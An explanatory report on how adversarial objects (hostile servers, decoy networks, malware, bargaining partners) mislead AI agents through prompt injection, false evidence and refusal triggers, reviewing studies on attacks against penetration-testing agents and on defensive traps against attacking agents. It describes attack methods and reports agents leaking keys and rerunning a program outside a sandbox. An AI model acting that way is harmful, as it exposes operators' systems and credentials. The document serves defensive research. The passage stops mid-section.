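# When the object of an AI agent's task is also its adversary

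## What changes when an agent's object can shape what it reads

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, calls a tool such as a web browser or a command line, reads the result and chooses again. People now use agents for tasks in which someone else may work against the agent. An agent may probe a server while the server's defenders feed the agent decoys, or inspect a suspicious program written to pass inspection. It may haggle with a seller, or review a manuscript whose author wants a good report. The *object* of the task is what the task is about, here the server, program, seller or manuscript, and the *operator* is the person or organisation the agent works for. An object is *adversarial* when its owner or author shapes what the agent reads in order to change what the agent does or concludes.

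Human investigators faced this problem long before language models did. Malware analysts run suspicious programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, so malware authors began writing programs that look for signs of a sandbox and quit when they find one. The sample in Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) checks the machine's firmware, network adapter and running processes for traces of a virtual machine. It also carries a message to AI analysis tools, the first such attempt that the company's researchers had seen. Defenders also use deception, including honeypots, which are decoy systems or services that attract intruders and let their owners observe them. *AgentTrap* (2026), a paper on misleading attack agents, describes honeypots as a way to draw malicious activity away from production systems and collect intelligence. A canary is a smaller decoy,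 such as a false password, that raises an alert when someone reads or uses it. Negotiators also bluff, as when a seller mentions another interested buyer who may not exist.

The analyst, the intruder and the buyer all have to look at something the other side prepared for them. An agent does too, and it has an added weakness that comes from how a language model takes in text.

### The agent loop

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, set out the loop in a form that later agent research builds on. At step *t* the agent receives an observation *o*ₜ from its environment and takes an action *a*ₜ according to a policy π(*a*ₜ | *c*ₜ), a rule that gives each possible action a probability. The context *c*ₜ is the record so far:

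*c*ₜ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ)

Yao and colleagues also let the model write "thoughts", passages of reasoning that change nothing in the outside world but enter the context and affect later steps. Unless the software trims the context, a misleading observation at step 3 is still part of the input at step 30, along with the model's own reasoning about it.

Besides observations and actions, the context in a working product holds a system prompt with the developer's standing instructions, the menu of tools, and the user's request (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026, *RAISED*). Only the observations come from outside the agent's trust boundary. Suppose an agent is checking whether a website leaks customer records. It requests the home page and reads the returned code. It notices a login form, tries it, reads the error message, and uses it to choose its next attempt. Every observation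 in this sequence comes from the website.

According to *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a technical post by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), current agents generally have to combine the developer's trusted instructions with task data in a single input to the model. David C goes further in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, writing that inside the model there are no instructions or data, only a next token (a word or piece of a word) to predict.

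Engineers have fixed this fault in other technologies. Telephone switches once took their control commands over the same line that carried the voice, so a caller could whistle commands into the phone. Schneier (2024) recalls in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* that a redesign moved the commands to a separate channel, which was standard by the 1980s. Databases had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into an ordinary form field. Parameterised queries solve it because the database engine never interprets the contents of the field as a command.

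Nobody has built the equivalent for language models. Developers label text as coming from the user or from a tool, and they train models to give the user's text priority. But *AgentLSD* (Golinelli, Drago and colleagues, 2026) observes that the labels only mark a boundary. The model still has to judge from the meaning of a passage whether it carries any authority. David C doubts that training and labelling will ever close the gap completely, and advises developers to limit what a fooled model can do.

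### Prompt injection, false evidence and refusal triggers

Prompt injection is text that someone places in material a model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. In David C's recruiting example, a company asks a model to score whether each CV meets its requirements, and one candidate hides a line in the CV that tells the model to approve it for interview. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) named this *indirect* prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*, because the attacker never talks to the model and only writes something that the model will later retrieve. They compared having a model process untrusted text to running untrusted code.

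Whether a sentence is an injection depends on the user's task as well as the wording. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document with a sentence asking the reader to send the completed report to an address below. That sentence is content to report if the user wants a summary, but a legitimate command if the user has asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions. A filter that receives only the sentence cannot distinguish the two cases.

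False evidence can lead an agent to a wrong conclusion without giving it any instruction. Suppose an agent investigating a possible break-in finds a log entry, forged by the intruder, that marks the problem as remediated. The agent may well close the case, and a detector that searches for stray commands will find none. This example comes from Golinelli and colleagues, who group false evidence and prompt injection together as "adversarial task contamination". Later cases keep the two separate because the distinction matters. According to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind study exposes six traps*, researchers at Google DeepMind drew a similar line between buried instructions and emotional or authoritative-sounding content that skews an agent's reasoning.

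Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, explain why it is hard to train models to resist false evidence. Developers want models to defer to outside sources, because a model that checks its sources invents fewer facts. The same deference makes the model easier to deceive when the sources are false. The paper also describes an attack in which an adversary adds fabricated papers that cite one another in a circle. An agent that follows the citations spends its limited number of steps going around the circle, whether or not it believes the papers.

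As a safety measure, developers build models, and separate programs that monitor them, to refuse certain subjects. A refusal trigger is text meant to set off such a refusal so that the agent stops its task. *Prompt Injections for Defense* (Schneier, 2026) gives the example of a reference to "Tank Man", the protester who stood in front of tanks near Tiananmen Square in 1989. Any reader can see that the reference is harmless, but it can trigger a refusal in models from Chinese developers. Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026), a working paper from a company that sells canaries, uses the name "context bomb" for a trigger that a defender places in an intruder's path.

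One short passage can halt a long task because it stays in the agent's growing context at every later step. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a guide for developers who use its models, warns that after a refusal by the company's monitoring software, refusals continue until the developer removes or rephrases the turn that caused the first one, or clears the conversation. Anthropic recommends resetting the context automatically or passing the request to another model, and an operator who has prepared to do either may lose only some time. As Schneier notes, the passage has no effect on a model without refusal safeguards.

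These categories overlap in practice. A trigger can be an injected order to do something forbidden, in which case the adversary relies on the agent to disobey it.

### Incidental and adversarial objects

Most research on prompt injection began with cases where an agent comes across planted text by chance. For example, a user asks an agent for a museum's opening hours, and one of the pages it visits contains a line that a stranger planted for any agent that might read it. Greshake and colleagues described attackers who put such text in public sources that a search is likely to retrieve. Because the user doesn't need the stranger's text, the agent can drop the page, take the hours from the museum's own site and complete the task.

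Some defences separate the user's instruction, which determines what to do, from the page, which supplies facts. *PlanGuard* (2026) proposes one such defence and assumes that in normal use, retrieved content should have no influence on the agent's decision-making logic. This assumption works well when a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a certain file, because the agent can plan both steps (read the file, send the money) before it has read anything.

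Many ordinary tasks break the assumption. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a checkout page that asks the customer to log in first. The agent should follow this request, even though it comes from a third party and changes the plan. Dhouib and colleagues mention a site that asks the user to enter a code from their inbox. An agent that ignored every instruction in the content it read would be hard to hijack, but it would leave much of its work unfinished.

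When an agent's object is adversarial, the agent cannot avoid reading material that the adversary controls. *AgentTrap* notes that an agent testing a network service has to infer the service's state mainly from the service's own responses. *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (2026), a survey of such agents, treats the system under test as itself an untrusted source of information. An agent that analyses malware cannot skip the functions that the malware's author wrote, since its operator wants those explained. The adversary had most reason to prepare the passages that the agent most needs to read closely. The agent must also act on what it reads there, because it uses the reply to one probe to choose the next.

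Dhouib and colleagues count a defended model as successful if it behaves on tampered material the way the original model behaves on the clean version. This standard suits a web page with a planted line, because the page remains when the line is deleted. It also suits a server with decoys, and Golinelli and colleagues built their experiments on such pairs, using the same security puzzle with and without traps. But a malware sample has no clean version, because the adversary wrote all of it, and the same is true of a bargaining partner's messages. Here an agent cannot aim to behave as though the adversary had written nothing, so it has to use the material as evidence about its author without believing what it says.

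Adversaries are seldom free to write anything they like, and their constraints leave facts that an agent can test. A server must keep serving its customers, malware must still do its damage, and a seller who invents too much may lose the sale. Golinelli and colleagues rely on this when they say that a person or an agent can reject a misleading cue by checking it against direct evidence. Zhan and colleagues assume that the agents they model have no independent way to verify what they read. Each assumption is reasonable for some objects. An agent can test a server's claim about itself by trying what the server says it can do, but it usually can't find out whether a seller really has another buyer.

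### Three questions for every case

Security researchers describe an attack by its threat model, which states what the adversary controls, sees and wants, and what the defender relies on. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. For each case of an adversarial object, it is enough to ask what the adversary controls, what it can see and what it wants.

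The adversary usually controls only the object. Golinelli and colleagues describe an adversary who chooses the wording, placement, visibility and plausibility of what the agent finds, but cannot touch the model, its prompt or its tools. *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* also considers adversaries who can alter the model or attack the architecture that coordinates several agents, but judges influence over the text an agent reads at run time to be the most realistic threat to agents in use. An adversary with that influence may control anything from one comment field to every response a server sends. The adversary can also show the agent text that people are unlikely to see. In an example from Chang and colleagues, an instruction sits in a comment in a page's code, which the agent receives but a browser does not display on the page.

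Adversaries differ more in how much they can see than in how much they control. Someone who releases a malware sample does not normally watch the analysis, though they may have tried the file on popular models beforehand. The traps in *AgentLSD* are fixed before the agent starts and are the same for every agent. But the defender in *AgentTrap* observes the agent's interactions with the target and controls the responses, and a bargaining partner sees every offer. An adversary who can watch the agent can be an adaptive attacker, one who changes approach in response to the particular agent or defence. An agent's record against fixed traps is weak evidence of how it would fare against an adaptive attacker.

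The adversary may want the agent to take an action, such as disclosing a file or running a program, or to form a false belief, for instance that a sample is harmless. Some adversaries only want the agent to waste its budget or give up, and a seller wants a higher price. What counts as a failure depends on the adversary's goal. Researchers commonly report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches a stated goal, but Dhouib and colleagues caution that a model can lower this rate by ending its work early. Stopping early is at least a partial defence against an attacker trying to steal data, but it gives a malware author who wanted no analysis done the intended result.

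"Adversary" here describes a party's position relative to the agent and does not imply that the party is in the wrong. In *AgentTrap*, the agent's operator is breaking into a network service, and the adversary who deceives the agent is the service's defender. Tracebit likewise plants its triggers against intruders. A method that makes agents harder to mislead therefore helps an intruder's agent as well as an auditor's.

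Not all influence on an agent is an attack. A seller can properly open high and keep their lowest acceptable price private, even though both are attempts to shape what the buyer's agent concludes. A false claim about a rival buyer is less clear-cut, since some negotiators expect such claims and others consider them dishonest. A hidden line in the seller's message that orders the agent to accept is no longer bargaining, because it bypasses the buyer's interests. One rough test is whether the buyer, after reading the whole exchange, would still recognise it as a negotiation. The same test allows a flattering abstract in a manuscript, which is normal, but not a concealed instruction to the reviewing agent.

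## Penetration-testing agents attacked by the systems they test

A penetration test is an attack that a system's owner authorises to find weaknesses before an intruder uses them. NIST (2008) announced the US government's technical guide to such testing, and RSI Security's *NIST’s Penetration Testing Recommendations Explained* summarises the procedure in four phases: planning, discovery, attack and reporting. In planning, the tester and the owner agree which machines are in scope and what the tester may do to them. In discovery, the tester finds out which of the target's network services respond and what software they run. The tester then tries the suspected weaknesses, often chaining several small ones together, and reports what worked.

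Security tools automated many of these steps long ago. A port scanner lists the services a machine offers, and other programs try known exploits against them. But according to *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents*, a human analyst still had to read the output and decide what to do next. Agents now do that too. For example, the model might read the version number a mail server reports, connect it with a published flaw and pick a tool to test for that flaw.

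*Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues, 2026) divides such an agent into two parts. The *orchestrator* runs the model's loop, keeps its memory and access keys, and applies any rules the developers wrote. The *worker* executes the commands that the model chooses. It usually runs in a container, a kind of sandbox that has its own files and programs but shares the core of the operating system with the *host*, the operator's machine. Normally only the worker interacts with the target, and it returns its output to the orchestrator as the model's next observation.

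A penetration-testing agent's observations come from the target, including the evidence it uses to judge whether an attack has succeeded. The work makes this more dangerous because the agent is supposed to pursue things that an ordinary assistant has no reason to pursue, such as a stray password or an unexplained program on a website. *Oh Hai AI! Pwning AI Pentesters* (Vervier, 2026), a talk at the TROOPERS security conference, describes these agents as nosy, intrusive and aggressive by design.

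A target can contain attacks on the agent even when its owner ordered the test, because owners don't write everything on their own systems. Customers post comments, suppliers provide code, and an earlier intruder may still be inside. Some agents also work without the owner's consent, for a military or a criminal group, which gives the owner a reason to hit back. Pasquini and colleagues mention such counter-attacks, though they study the hostile target mainly as a worst case. They argue that an agent that does little damage while someone is trying to misdirect it should also do little damage when it misreads a page on its own.

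### What a malicious server did to CAI

Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025) published early measurements of such attacks in *Cybersecurity AI*. They tested the Cybersecurity AI framework (CAI), an open-source set of testing agents from Alias Robotics, where Mayoral-Vilches works. Rynning, of Oracle, had found and reported the weakness.

In the main demonstration, a CAI agent examined a web server that the attacker controlled. The server first returned unremarkable technical details, then a page with an injected note about a supposed vulnerability. The agent reported a security flaw and prepared to run a command from the page, which would have given the attacker a command line on the operator's side. The researchers then stopped it. In another version, the agent sent the server its own configuration, including an access key for a paid service.

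The researchers tried 14 variants ten times each. The attack succeeded in 128 of 140 attempts (91.4%), in about 20 seconds on average, and the least effective category worked 70% of the time. CAI already wrapped server responses in a label with an instruction to treat them as data. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning think the label backfired because the model took it as a sign that the responses were trustworthy, but they report no comparison with unlabelled responses.

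The proposed defence has four layers. The agent's commands run in a disposable container. A filter checks web responses for signs of injection before the model reads them, and another check blocks the agent from writing certain kinds of disguised script. The last layer screens the agent's inputs and outputs using both pattern matching and a model. With all four in place, none of the 140 attempts succeeded, and the added delay averaged 12 milliseconds.

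That result is weaker than it looks. The test reused attacks that the developers already had when they wrote the filters, and some of the filters search for patterns from those attacks. The test included no adaptive attacker. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning call the protection fragile and expect new model capabilities to make it possible to bypass.

### A believable story instead of an instruction

Pasquini had earlier co-written Mantis, a defence that uses injected text to misdirect attacking agents. By 2026, Pasquini and colleagues considered such text mostly ineffective because current models recognised it, so they designed an attack that contains no instructions.

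"You don’t need a prompt injection when you have a good story", Pasquini and Bazyli write in *Red Teaming the AI Red-team*, the slides of a talk on the first ten systems they examined. In one of their experiments, the target looked like a careless developer's web server. It held a program that seemed necessary for finishing the test, along with documents that made the program look genuine. Nothing told the agent to run the program, but doing so was the sensible next step for a tester who believed the server was real. Running it gave the attacker control of the worker.

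The later paper covers twelve systems, all open source, and measures how often the story works. For its large trial, the researchers rebuilt ten of them in a common test framework, using the original prompts and tools. They ran each system against three prepared targets with six models that were among the strongest available in June 2026, for a total of 180 runs. In 176 of these (97.8%), the agent ran the attacker's program, even though it had been instructed that the environment was untrusted and had inspected the program first. In the other four, the model refused to begin a penetration test.

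Each combination ran only once, so the differences between models mean little. The attack succeeded in all 30 runs with Claude Opus 4.8 and 27 of 30 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused to start the other three. The overall rate is convincing, at least for three targets that experts had prepared carefully. The researchers work for Cracken, which sells its own AI security testing, so they have some interest in finding fault with free alternatives. They do name the exact version of each system, so others can check the results.

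This is false evidence, in the terms of the previous section. To resist it, an agent would have to recognise the program as dangerous or refuse to run anything that the target supplies. Pasquini and Bazyli think it is harder in penetration testing than in other settings to tell hacking the target apart from being hacked by it. Testers routinely handle suspicious programs, so a rule against doing so would prevent much of their work.

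### From the worker to the operator's machine

Once an attacker controls the worker, how much further they can get depends on the ordinary software around the model. The twelve systems had many faults in common in that software.

| What the attacker could do | Systems, of 12 | Common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Use the worker against other targets | 12 | Guardrails check the model's proposals, not the worker's actions |
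| Steal keys or records | 11 | The worker can reach secrets it does not need |
| Remain after the engagement ends | 10 | The worker can change files that the system loads later |
| Reach the host in some form | 10 | No sandbox, or a sandbox with too many privileges |
| Run any code on the host | 8 | The same |

Records stolen from an agent can matter more than stolen keys, because its logs may hold passwords and details of unfixed vulnerabilities from tests of other clients. In a system called RedAmon, the worker held an internal key that gave access to the stored sessions of every user on the installation.

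An attacker can also use the worker to attack a third party, and the traffic then comes from the operator's address. The operator would see this only in the worker's raw logs, not in the product's normal display. Seven of the systems had guardrails that might have prevented such an attack. RedAmon, for example, barred its agent from about 150 sensitive domains, including those of governments and banks. All seven failed because they checked only the commands that the model proposed, not the code that the attacker was already running on the worker.

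In ten systems, the attacker could alter the product's own code or configuration, so that the next engagement started out compromised even though the worker had been reset. Pasquini and colleagues also describe a less dependable form of persistence, in which the attacker leaves text in the agent's long-term memory or saved skills. For this to work, the text has to reach the model again and the model has to act on it.

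CAI was one of the eight systems in which attacks gained full control of the host, a year after its developers had published their four layers. The auditors had switched on the optional protections. CAI's guardrails checked for injected instructions, but its container ran with full privileges, which left little separation between the container and the host.

### What a sandbox stops

Sandboxes often failed to protect the host. Nine of the twelve systems had one, and the attacker still reached the host in some form in seven of those nine and took it over completely in five. In the three systems without a sandbox, the first success gave the attacker the host immediately.

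These sandboxes mostly failed because developers had weakened them, often to let a port scanner work. Port scanners build unusual network packets, which containers forbid by default, so developers grant the container extra permissions, and many grant far more than the scanner needs. Some containers had access to the service that manages all containers on the host, which amounts to control of the host. Others shared the host's network, where the orchestrator accepted requests without authentication. An attacker could exploit these faults without any flaw in the container technology. Such flaws do occur, and Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning warn that one in the container software or the operating system's kernel could let an attacker out of even a well-configured sandbox.

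The two exceptions, STRIX and Artemis, are the best evidence that isolation is worth the effort. The auditors found no reliable route to the host in either, and in STRIX they found no way to steal secrets or persist. This doesn't prove that no route exists, but the attacker gained much less from the same initial success.

Even in STRIX, the attacker controlled the worker and could use it to attack third parties. A sandbox that protects the host does not by itself limit where the worker sends traffic, and it cannot protect a password that the agent needs inside the sandbox.

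It also matters who decides when the sandbox applies. Pasquini and Bazyli describe a demonstration in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran a suspicious program in a sandbox without network access. The sandbox blocked an attempted connection, and the agent took the resulting error as a sign of malware and refused to continue. In a second demonstration, the agent accepted a false technical explanation for the program's failure and reran the program outside the sandbox. The sandbox had worked both times, but in the second demonstration the agent had the authority to bypass it, so the adversary only needed to give the agent a reason to do so.

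### Three rules for building a testing agent

The talk reduces the findings to three rules, and the paper works them out as an architecture.

The first is to assume that the worker will be compromised. Pasquini and colleagues see no way to rule out manipulation of the model when the agent's job requires broad powers and constant contact with hostile material. A designer can still limit what a compromised worker can reach. The worker should hold no keys or other secrets, and it should share files and a network with the orchestrator only as far as the task requires. Tools that need special permissions belong in small, separate workers. A port-scanning worker, for example, would offer the model a few scanning options and no way to run other code.

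The next rule is that the model should never decide when to enforce a policy. A model misled by an adversary may conclude that the policy doesn't apply, as the sandbox case shows. In the proposed architecture, all of the worker's traffic passes through a checkpoint outside it. The checkpoint allows connections only to destinations on an approved list, which the operator can edit but the agent can't.

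Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026) reach a similar position in *Agentic Security*, after building their own testing platform. They call an instruction such as "only test the authorised host" a request, not a control, because the model may ignore it by chance, lose track of it in a long session, or follow contrary text in the target. Their alternative is a fixed program that checks every proposed tool call against the authorised scope, and they argue formally that even a fully compromised model cannot get an out-of-scope call past it. The audit of the twelve systems exposes a gap in this guarantee, which covers only calls the model proposes. A hostile program already running on the worker can open its own connections, so actual traffic must be checked as well.

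The last rule is to treat everything the worker produces as malicious. Its output enters the model's context, the agent's memory and the final report. The operator may also open a file from the test on their own computer, which lets the attacker bypass every barrier between worker and host. Pasquini and colleagues recommend a single narrow channel for files, with inspection and, where practical, human approval. They also recommend a fresh worker for each engagement.

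Human approval suits rare events, such as adding a new skill to the agent. An agent writes to its memory too often for a person to review every entry, and the researchers know of no automatic check that could reliably replace that review. They suggest carrying as little memory as possible from one engagement to the next, which means the agent loses some of what it might have learned. The rules also do not fully prevent misuse of the worker, which can still do harm within its network access. The researchers propose the architecture because it closes the routes they used, but they do not report attacking a finished version.

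### A login page that the agent cannot check

Logins remain a difficulty even when the worker is well contained. Many websites use a separate service, called an identity provider, to handle them. The site redirects the visitor to the provider's domain, where the visitor enters a password, and the provider confirms the visitor's identity to the site. To test what a logged-in customer can do, an agent has to follow the redirect and enter credentials that its operator supplied.

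The adversary in Vervier's talk doesn't need to control the target. They mention another login service in a place where outsiders can write, such as a support ticket or a public bug report. An agent that finds the mention while exploring may assume the service is part of the target and try its credentials there. Vervier stresses that this isn't prompt injection, since the planted text is only a claim about where people log in. A sandbox doesn't prevent this, because the credentials leave through an ordinary login, which the test requires.

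The TROOPERS conference's outline of the talk *Counteroffensive AI* rejects four remedies. A list of approved providers leaves out the private ones that companies run for themselves. Checking where a redirect came from fails for undocumented services. Better prompting doesn't enable the agent to verify that a domain is legitimate, and asking a person removes the autonomy that vendors are selling.

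The argument about prompts is sound. An adversary can make a planted reference read exactly like a real one, so the page doesn't contain the fact the agent lacks, and advice on how to read it won't help. The other rejections are less convincing for an authorised test. The owner usually knows which identity providers the company uses and can list them during planning. TROOPERS briefly makes an exception for cases where one knows in advance what the target will look like. Asking a person about each new login domain also seems a modest burden, and the network checkpoint could block all other destinations. A list works badly when the test is meant to find services the owner has forgotten, and the operator then has to choose between gaps in the test and some risk of a leak.

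Vervier accepts that leaks will happen and advises companies to create accounts solely for the test, change the credentials immediately afterwards and search user-written content for planted references. The first two measures make a stolen password nearly useless within days, even if the agent was deceived. How often real products leak credentials this way is unknown, because the talk demonstrates the leak without giving a success rate.

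### Threats beyond the target's replies

*Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents*, the September 2026 review, treats a hostile target as one of several sources of attack. It sorts attacks into six groups. In three of them, an adversary attacks the model by poisoning its original training data, tampering with its later fine-tuning, or manipulating what it reads in use. The other three involve what an agent adds to the model, which is its memory and document stores, its messages to other agents, and its tools. Attacks often span more than one group. For example, a misleading page can lead to hostile code on the worker, which can then plant text in the agent's memory for the next engagement. The review concludes that defending any single point is not enough.

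The review also explains why safety filters made for chatbots work poorly for penetration-testing agents. Their designers assumed a person in the conversation, trusted inputs and text-only output. An authorised command can also differ very little from an unauthorised one. For example, scanning the client's server is part of the job, but running the same scan on a neighbouring address could be an offence. A filter based on how dangerous a command sounds cannot distinguish the two, because authorisation depends on the agreement with the client.

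The review rates 20 testing frameworks, and none has low exposure to manipulation through content it reads while running. The ratings are based on published designs, not attacks, and a design can change. For example, the review rates the well-known framework PentestGPT as only moderately exposed to tool abuse, partly because a person approves its commands. But the version that Pasquini and colleagues audited in 2026 ran without human approval, and they could steal its model keys and persist in it across sessions.

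Noumi and colleagues also describe a risk that can arise without an adversary. Midway through their project, a component that wrote test attacks began refusing work it had done the week before, because the model's provider had changed its safety filter. An operator who overlooks such a change may conclude that the target has become secure when the agent has only stopped testing it. A refusal trigger planted in the target could mislead the operator in the same way. Noumi and colleagues run a set of known checks at the start of each campaign to catch changes in the provider's filter, but these would miss a trigger that the agent meets halfway through. They also have the agent's report mark any part of the test that ran out of time, so that slowing the agent down does not produce a clean result.

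Buyers currently have little independent evidence about which products resist manipulation. In April 2026, the security foundation OWASP released a first version of its *Autonomous Penetration Testing Standard*, which lists 173 requirements for such products. Of these, 23 cover resistance to manipulation, including prompt injection and attempts to widen a test's scope. OWASP has no certification body for the standard and lets vendors assess their own products.

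## Networks designed to mislead attacking agents

An agent that breaks into a network without permission depends on what it reads there, just as an authorised tester's agent does, and the adversary who shapes that material is the network's defender. Before any attack, the defender can plant decoys and false records where an intruder is likely to look but ordinary users are not. The defender may want the agent to give up, waste its budget or set off an alarm. Some defenders also want to gain access to the computer that the agent runs on.

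Two measurements matter for such defences: how often the trap works, and how often the intruder reaches the real target. An intruder can fall for a trap and still reach the target.

### Mantis: stalling the intruder or striking back

Mantis, described in *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024), is one of the earliest defences of this kind. It is designed for a defender who doesn't know the weaknesses in their own system or which model the intruder uses. Mantis runs fake services, such as a file server that accepts anonymous logins, beside the real ones. The fakes look easier to break into, so an agent tends to try them first.

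Mantis waits until the agent has exploited a decoy, which is good evidence of hostile intent. It then injects text into the decoy's reply, in a form that people don't normally see on their screens. The researchers also found that agents were easier to steer once they had made some progress.

The owner can use the injected text for either of two defences. In *passive* defence, the text sends the agent into a tarpit, a fake file system whose folders never end. The agent keeps searching for valuable data, and each long folder listing adds to its operator's bill for the model. In *active* defence, the text leads the agent to run a command that gives the defender control of the agent's machine.

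The researchers tested three open-source agents, mainly with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on three very easy practice machines, because the best agent failed on harder ones even without a defence. The agents usually succeeded against the undefended machines, but with Mantis running their success rate fell below 3%, and the defender achieved the chosen goal in about 95% of runs. Most of Mantis's failures came when an agent could not get into the decoy and turned to a real service instead. No agent tried to leave the tarpit, even when a single listing held thousands of folders.

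Those results are for the models of 2024. Pasquini now considers injected text mostly ineffective against current models, so the 95% figure is a poor guide to how Mantis would perform today.

### CHeaT: false evidence across a network

Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025), in *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, relied mostly on false evidence. Their tool, CHeaT, plants text in material that an attacking agent is likely to read, including log files, file names and the code of web pages. Only one of its 15 techniques requires prompt injection. The techniques follow six strategies: distorting the agent's picture of the system, diverting its attention, luring it into revealing itself, corrupting its reasoning, interfering with its role and getting it to run code.

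For example, one false log entry reports that administrators have fixed all known vulnerabilities, and an agent that believes the entry stops looking for them. Another technique uses a circle of files, each of which points to the next for a password. GPT-4o could recognise the circle, but it followed it again in case it had missed something.

The researchers first measured how agents responded to a single planted item. Across three agents and more than 4,000 items, the deception worked 55% to 68% of the time, depending on the model. Phrasing the items as injected instructions helped a few techniques but generally made them less effective, often because the model noticed the manipulation.

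Ayzenshteyn and colleagues then ran complete attacks on 11 practice machines, using the agent PentestGPT with GPT-4o. They attacked each machine three times with ten planted items and three times without. No attack on a defended machine got past the first stage, so they report a 100% success rate for the defense. That figure somewhat overstates the effect, because the agent never gained initial access to four of the 11 machines even when they were undefended. On the other seven the defense made a clear difference, but the test covered only one agent with one model, which is now old.

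### Tracebit's trial of refusal triggers

CHeaT's techniques include refusal triggers, which malware authors had already used against AI analysis tools. In July 2026, Tracebit reported a larger trial of these triggers as a defence. The company built an Amazon Web Services account with about 300 resources, made to look like a corporate production system. Deliberate configuration errors opened ten attack paths, ranging from collecting passwords to gaining full control of the account.

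Tracebit tested five models: two American (Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8) and three Chinese (Kimi K2.6, GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek 4 Pro). Each agent started with a low-privilege key and instructions to act as a security tester, explore the whole account and achieve as much as possible without destroying anything. Some runs used a clean account. In the others, Tracebit added one decoy secret that contained a refusal trigger. No agent received a warning about decoys. Tracebit scored 152 runs in total.

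| Result, averaged over the five models | Clean account | With one trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Full administrator access | 57% | 5% |
| Administrator access and a lasting foothold | 36% | 1% |
| At least one attack path completed | 91% | 15% |
| Attack paths completed per run | 1.53 | 0.16 |

Opus 4.8 gained administrator access in 93% of clean runs and in none of the runs with the trigger. GLM 5.2's rate fell from 64% to 6%. Kimi K2.6 was the least affected, but the share of its runs that completed any attack path still fell from 80% to 22%. Serious attacks declined most because agents usually had to search widely for a route to full control, and the search led them to the decoy. A few agents completed a smaller attack before reaching the decoy. Every run that completed an attack path also set off the decoy's alarm.

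A trigger that stops a model at the start of a conversation usually fails once the agent has read tens of thousands of tokens of other material, so Tracebit tested many candidates in a smaller simulated account and kept the ones that still worked. It also matched each trigger's subject to the model's provider, so a defender who doesn't know which model will attack may have to plant several triggers.

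The clean account had no decoy, so the trial does not strictly separate the trigger's effect from that of an ordinary decoy. An ordinary decoy probably explains little of the difference, though. In an earlier Tracebit study, canaries reliably detected intruding agents and gave defenders about eight minutes' warning, but Tracebit says the agents kept working in the meantime.

The trial left out some important cases: OpenAI's models, models with their safeguards removed, and intruders who adapt, for example by restarting the agent with the offending passage filtered out. Tracebit sells the decoys and has added the triggers to its product as an option, so it has a commercial interest in a good result. It has published the triggers, so others can repeat the test.

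In October, Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) reported 773 further runs with seven models, this time including some from OpenAI. Tracebit was now testing false evidence and excluded any run that ended in a refusal, so these runs do not show whether refusal triggers stop OpenAI's models. The comparison account did contain ordinary canaries, which makes the effect of the added deception easier to isolate. Agents reached at least one objective in 13 of 70 runs against all nine techniques, compared with 70 of 71 without them.

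One of the nine techniques was a fake security report that described the real targets as canaries. On its own, it cut four models' successful runs from 39 of 40 to 2 of 40. Even against all nine techniques, OpenAI's Astra reached an objective in 8 of 10 runs, though its runs lasted 81 minutes on average instead of 9.

### AgentTrap: asking the intruder for its key

Mantis, CHeaT and Tracebit prepare their text in advance, but the honeypot in *AgentTrap*, a paper from October 2026, uses a language model to write its replies during the attack. The honeypot sits inside a web application, at an address that ordinary users have no reason to visit. The model bases the replies on the real application's behaviour so that they stay consistent from one request to the next. If the agent keeps probing, the honeypot offers stronger hints of a weakness and eventually asks for an access key, as though the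 attack could not proceed without one. A deceived agent looks for a key on its own machine and sends it to the defender.

The experiment used eight publicly available agents with two models each. Every pairing attacked the application three times under each of four conditions, for 48 runs per condition. The application had a real database vulnerability at one address and the honeypot at another.

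| Condition | Reached the real target, of 48 | Lost the agent's key, of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 46 | – |
| Decoy with a fixed reply | 44 | 0 |
| Changing replies, key request after three interactions | 43 | 5 |
| AgentTrap | 38 | 9 |

AgentTrap did best on both measures, but its effect was mostly limited to two agents. All nine keys came from these two, five from CAI and four from pentestagent, as did six of the eight attacks that AgentTrap prevented. The other six agents together reached the real target in 35 of 36 runs without a defence and in 33 of 36 with AgentTrap. With so few runs, that difference could easily be due to chance.

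AIDA, Claude Code and PentestGPT kept their keys because the Claude models they ran on recognised an attempt to steal a credential and refused. CAI instructed its model to check replies for malicious content, yet it lost its key in five of six runs because the request looked like a normal part of the attack. The strength of the model also mattered. CAI and pentestagent lost their keys in all six runs with DeepSeek's lighter Flash model and in three of six with its Pro model.

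STRIX kept its key because its attack tools run in a sandbox that cannot reach the process holding the key, so even a fully deceived model cannot hand it over. Two other agents, pentest-ai and PentAGI, also kept their keys while using the same DeepSeek models as CAI, and *AgentTrap* does not explain why.

An attacking agent can refuse to give up its key and still reach the real target, as AIDA and Claude Code did in every run. AgentTrap leaves the real vulnerability open, so it protects the application only while the agent pursues the bait.

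### Moving the intruder to a copy

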